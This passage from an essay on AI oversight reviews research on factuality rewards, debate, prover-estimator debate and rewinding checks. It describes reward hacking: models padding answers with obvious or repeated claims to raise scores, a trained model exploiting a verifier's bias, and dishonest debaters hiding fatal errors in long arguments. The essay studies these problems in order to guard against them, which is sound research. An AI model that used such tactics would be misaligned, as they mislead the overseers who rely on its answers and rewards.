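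One possible reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues' reward penalised claims without evidence, while this one penalised only contradictions. In expert review, a developer who counts "cannot judge" as "false" could teach the model to avoid topics where the right specialist is hard to find.

Some published gains may also be hard to repeat. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five training methods, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues', and could not fully reproduce any of them. None of the five made the same 8-billion-parameter model substantially more factual, though this was a weak test of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, which got only a tenth of its original training. More worryingly, checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points,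 a bigger change than any of the training methods produced.

### Raising the score without improving the answer

If the model adds five uncontroversial claims to the hydrogen answer, such as that the town has a gas grid, the share of true claims rises from 80% to 90%, but the conclusion is still wrong. Restating one of the true claims in five different ways would have the same effect.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward favours answers with more claims even without the part for detail. When 80% of the claims are supported, an answer with five claims scores 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 on the first part of the formula, and one with 50 claims scores 40 ÷ 51 = 0.78. Amatya and colleagues found claims that were supported but irrelevant in about two fifths of the long answers they examined. Leaving out the irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 points. This probably overstates the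 problem, because a check by two people suggested that the software used to remove them had also removed many relevant claims. The untrained model's score fell by similar amounts, so training did not cause the irrelevant claims, but the reward did give credit for them.

In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how far padding can raise a score. They trained two models to write biographies made up mostly of obvious statements or of repetition, then scored the biographies against Wikipedia with FActScore.

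| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 is a much weaker model than Mistral 7B, but by stating the obvious it beat Mistral's ordinary biographies by 28 points.

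Core, the researchers' remedy, selects claims after the answer has been split and before anyone checks them. It gives each claim a weight:

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given only trivial facts about the subject)

For a biography, the trivial facts might be that the subject exists and is a person. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 95% likely given those facts has a weight of 0.05, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. Core leaves out claims that the trivial facts already imply. To remove repetition, it then looks for sets of the remaining claims in which no claim implies another, and picks the set with the highest total weight.

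In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half the correct claims in some biographies and then padded the text. The padded versions could score higher than the accurate originals on FActScore, but never did with Core. Core depends on other models to judge which claims imply which, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent every way of inflating a score. They also tested it as a measure, not as a reward during training. Core would not help with the original hydrogen answer, whose four true claims are all different and informative.

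A newer method, *Eat Your Precision* (2026), measures how much of a checklist an answer covers and what share of its content is both correct and necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. With equal weights, an answer that covers the whole checklist but is half padding earns 0.67. The hydrogen answer would earn less if the checklist included hydrogen's share of the heat, but the checklist's writer would have to know that this share mattered.

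### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Errors in an argument can be harder to recognise than padding, which is easy to see once someone looks for it. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments on debate, a method in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. In the experiments, people played the debaters. They broke their arguments into claims and followed one disputed claim down to smaller ones until the judge could settle it. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

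One example is a number so large that nobody can find its factors, although a quick test proves it has some. A dishonest debater argues it has none, because there are none below a certain value and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but nobody can say which without finding a factor. The debater can then split each range into smaller ones, which makes each claim more likely to be true.

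Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. Someone who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of picking the wrong one, and an expert who can't settle a step can honestly say that it is almost certainly right. The judge can't reject an argument just because it is long and depends on every step, since a sound argument can be like that too. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, one could construct a misleading argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. They expect the same problem to limit iterated amplification.

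They had already dealt with a simpler problem, in which true claims imply something misleading, by letting debaters dispute whether the claims support the answer. Linking claims serve a similar purpose, but they don't solve the harder problem, because the error nobody can find can be in a linking claim.

Dividing the steps among specialists may make this worse, although no experiment described here has tested it. The honest debater at least knew that the conclusion was wrong, whereas a specialist who sees only the steps in their own field may have no reason to doubt it. Simple verdicts also hide small doubts, which can add up over a long argument even if reviewers mark every step "true".

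But specialists can also shorten an argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts have concepts that let them reason in far fewer steps than a layperson would need. A gas engineer can judge the conversion from volume to heat as a single step, so there are fewer steps in which an error could go unnoticed.

Having someone estimate the conclusion by a different method would also help. An energy planner who knew that a similar blend had cut another town's emissions by 7% would doubt the 20% figure without knowing which claim was wrong. The system should let reviewers record such doubts and should not reward the answer until someone has resolved them.

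### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. This continues until a person judges a small claim directly. The prover gains if the estimator's later probabilities or the person's verdict show that an earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named.

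Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and still reject the conclusion, because its estimate is that exactly one is false. The prover can't reliably gain by challenging any single probability.

An honest prover can win if it knows the correct answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable, for a given number ρ, if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

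The paper's example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all its subclaims, a single error overturns it, so ρ equals the number of subclaims.

The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With five subclaims at each level, all necessary, this is 1/625 for three levels and 1/78,125 for six. Rewards this small would be hard to learn from. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. The factor 2^(3q) alone is 32,768 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten.

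The protocol is designed to fail safely, so it rejects even a true answer if no sufficiently stable argument supports it. This result is theoretical. The main theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but experiments would have to show whether training can produce one. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

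### Rewinding the model

Debate usually assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption by using one model and a checker that can rewind it. The checker saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first.

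The model first gives an answer for every judgment that its conclusion depends on. These could be judgments by human experts. The protocol checks that the conclusion follows from the answers, and the checker compares a random sample of them with the experts' real judgments. This works if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share of the answers were wrong. A false conclusion then requires more than that share of wrong answers. If the share is 5%, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, whether there are a thousand answers or a million.

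Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier in place of the human judge. The conclusion to be checked was a majority vote of up to 67 million judgments, and the checker needed only about 76 of them. For the largest computations, the model's part took about 60 times as long as calculating the answer directly.

The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the checker doesn't rewind, such as an outside file. It also holds only if the judge's answer to a question never depends on earlier questions, which may not be true of a person.

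The hydrogen conclusion is not robust, because one wrong link changes it. Both methods also assume that the rule for combining the subclaims is correct. If that rule leaves out the energy content of hydrogen, the methods could find no errors in a calculation that uses the wrong formula. They seem better suited to conclusions with many separate pieces of support, such as a large set of clinical trials.

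### What training on specialists' verdicts might favour

None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts of specialists from different fields, so the effects have to be inferred. One risk is that some reviewers are more lenient than others. If one reviewer approves 10% of false claims and another approves 50%, a false claim earns a reward five times as often when its label sends it to the lenient reviewer. Training would then produce more answers that lead to that label, even without any intent to deceive. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw something similar with a verifier model that rated answers from 0 to 10. The model they trained learned to exploit the verifier's bias towards certain styles.

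Training could also favour answers whose weak steps lie between fields. Suppose the model writes two answers to the town's question. One is the original hydrogen answer, and the reviewer of its conclusion checks only the arithmetic, so all five claims pass and the reward is 1. The other correctly predicts a 7% cut and explains the energy calculation in eight claims. A reviewer rejects one of those claims by mistake, so the reward is 7/8. Training would make the wrong answer more likely, because the right one stated more steps for reviewers to check.

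A developer can reduce these risks by having a separate model assign the expertise labels, adjusting for each reviewer's leniency, and withholding reward from any conclusion whose linking claims nobody has judged. The developer can also keep some reviewers out of training and use them only for testing. If approval rises among the training reviewers but not the others, the model has probably learned the first group's weaknesses.

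### The alternative of one generalist's preference

A single generalist who compares whole answers would avoid the problem of labels, but would be a lenient reviewer in almost every field. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people without the relevant expertise became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. Training a model on the preferences of non-experts would reward wrong answers that persuade them. For example, a pipeline engineer is much less likely than a council member to believe a false claim about gas pipes.

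Chen, Asai and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though they used AI judges. Training Qwen3-8B on a general judge's ratings of overall quality raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's rating by only 0.1 on its ten-point scale. Training the model instead on the share of its claims that were supported reduced the share of false claims to 40.6%.

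The claim checker could consult documents, so its advantage may come from better information rather than from splitting the answer. The all-or-nothing reward, which compared the whole answer with documents, did slightly better, at 37.5%. These results support getting verdicts from people who know the subject, but they don't show that each person should see only one claim.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on specialists' verdicts on claims and links, and the other on generalists' preferences between whole answers. Experts who took no part in the training could then work together to judge whole answers from both copies.
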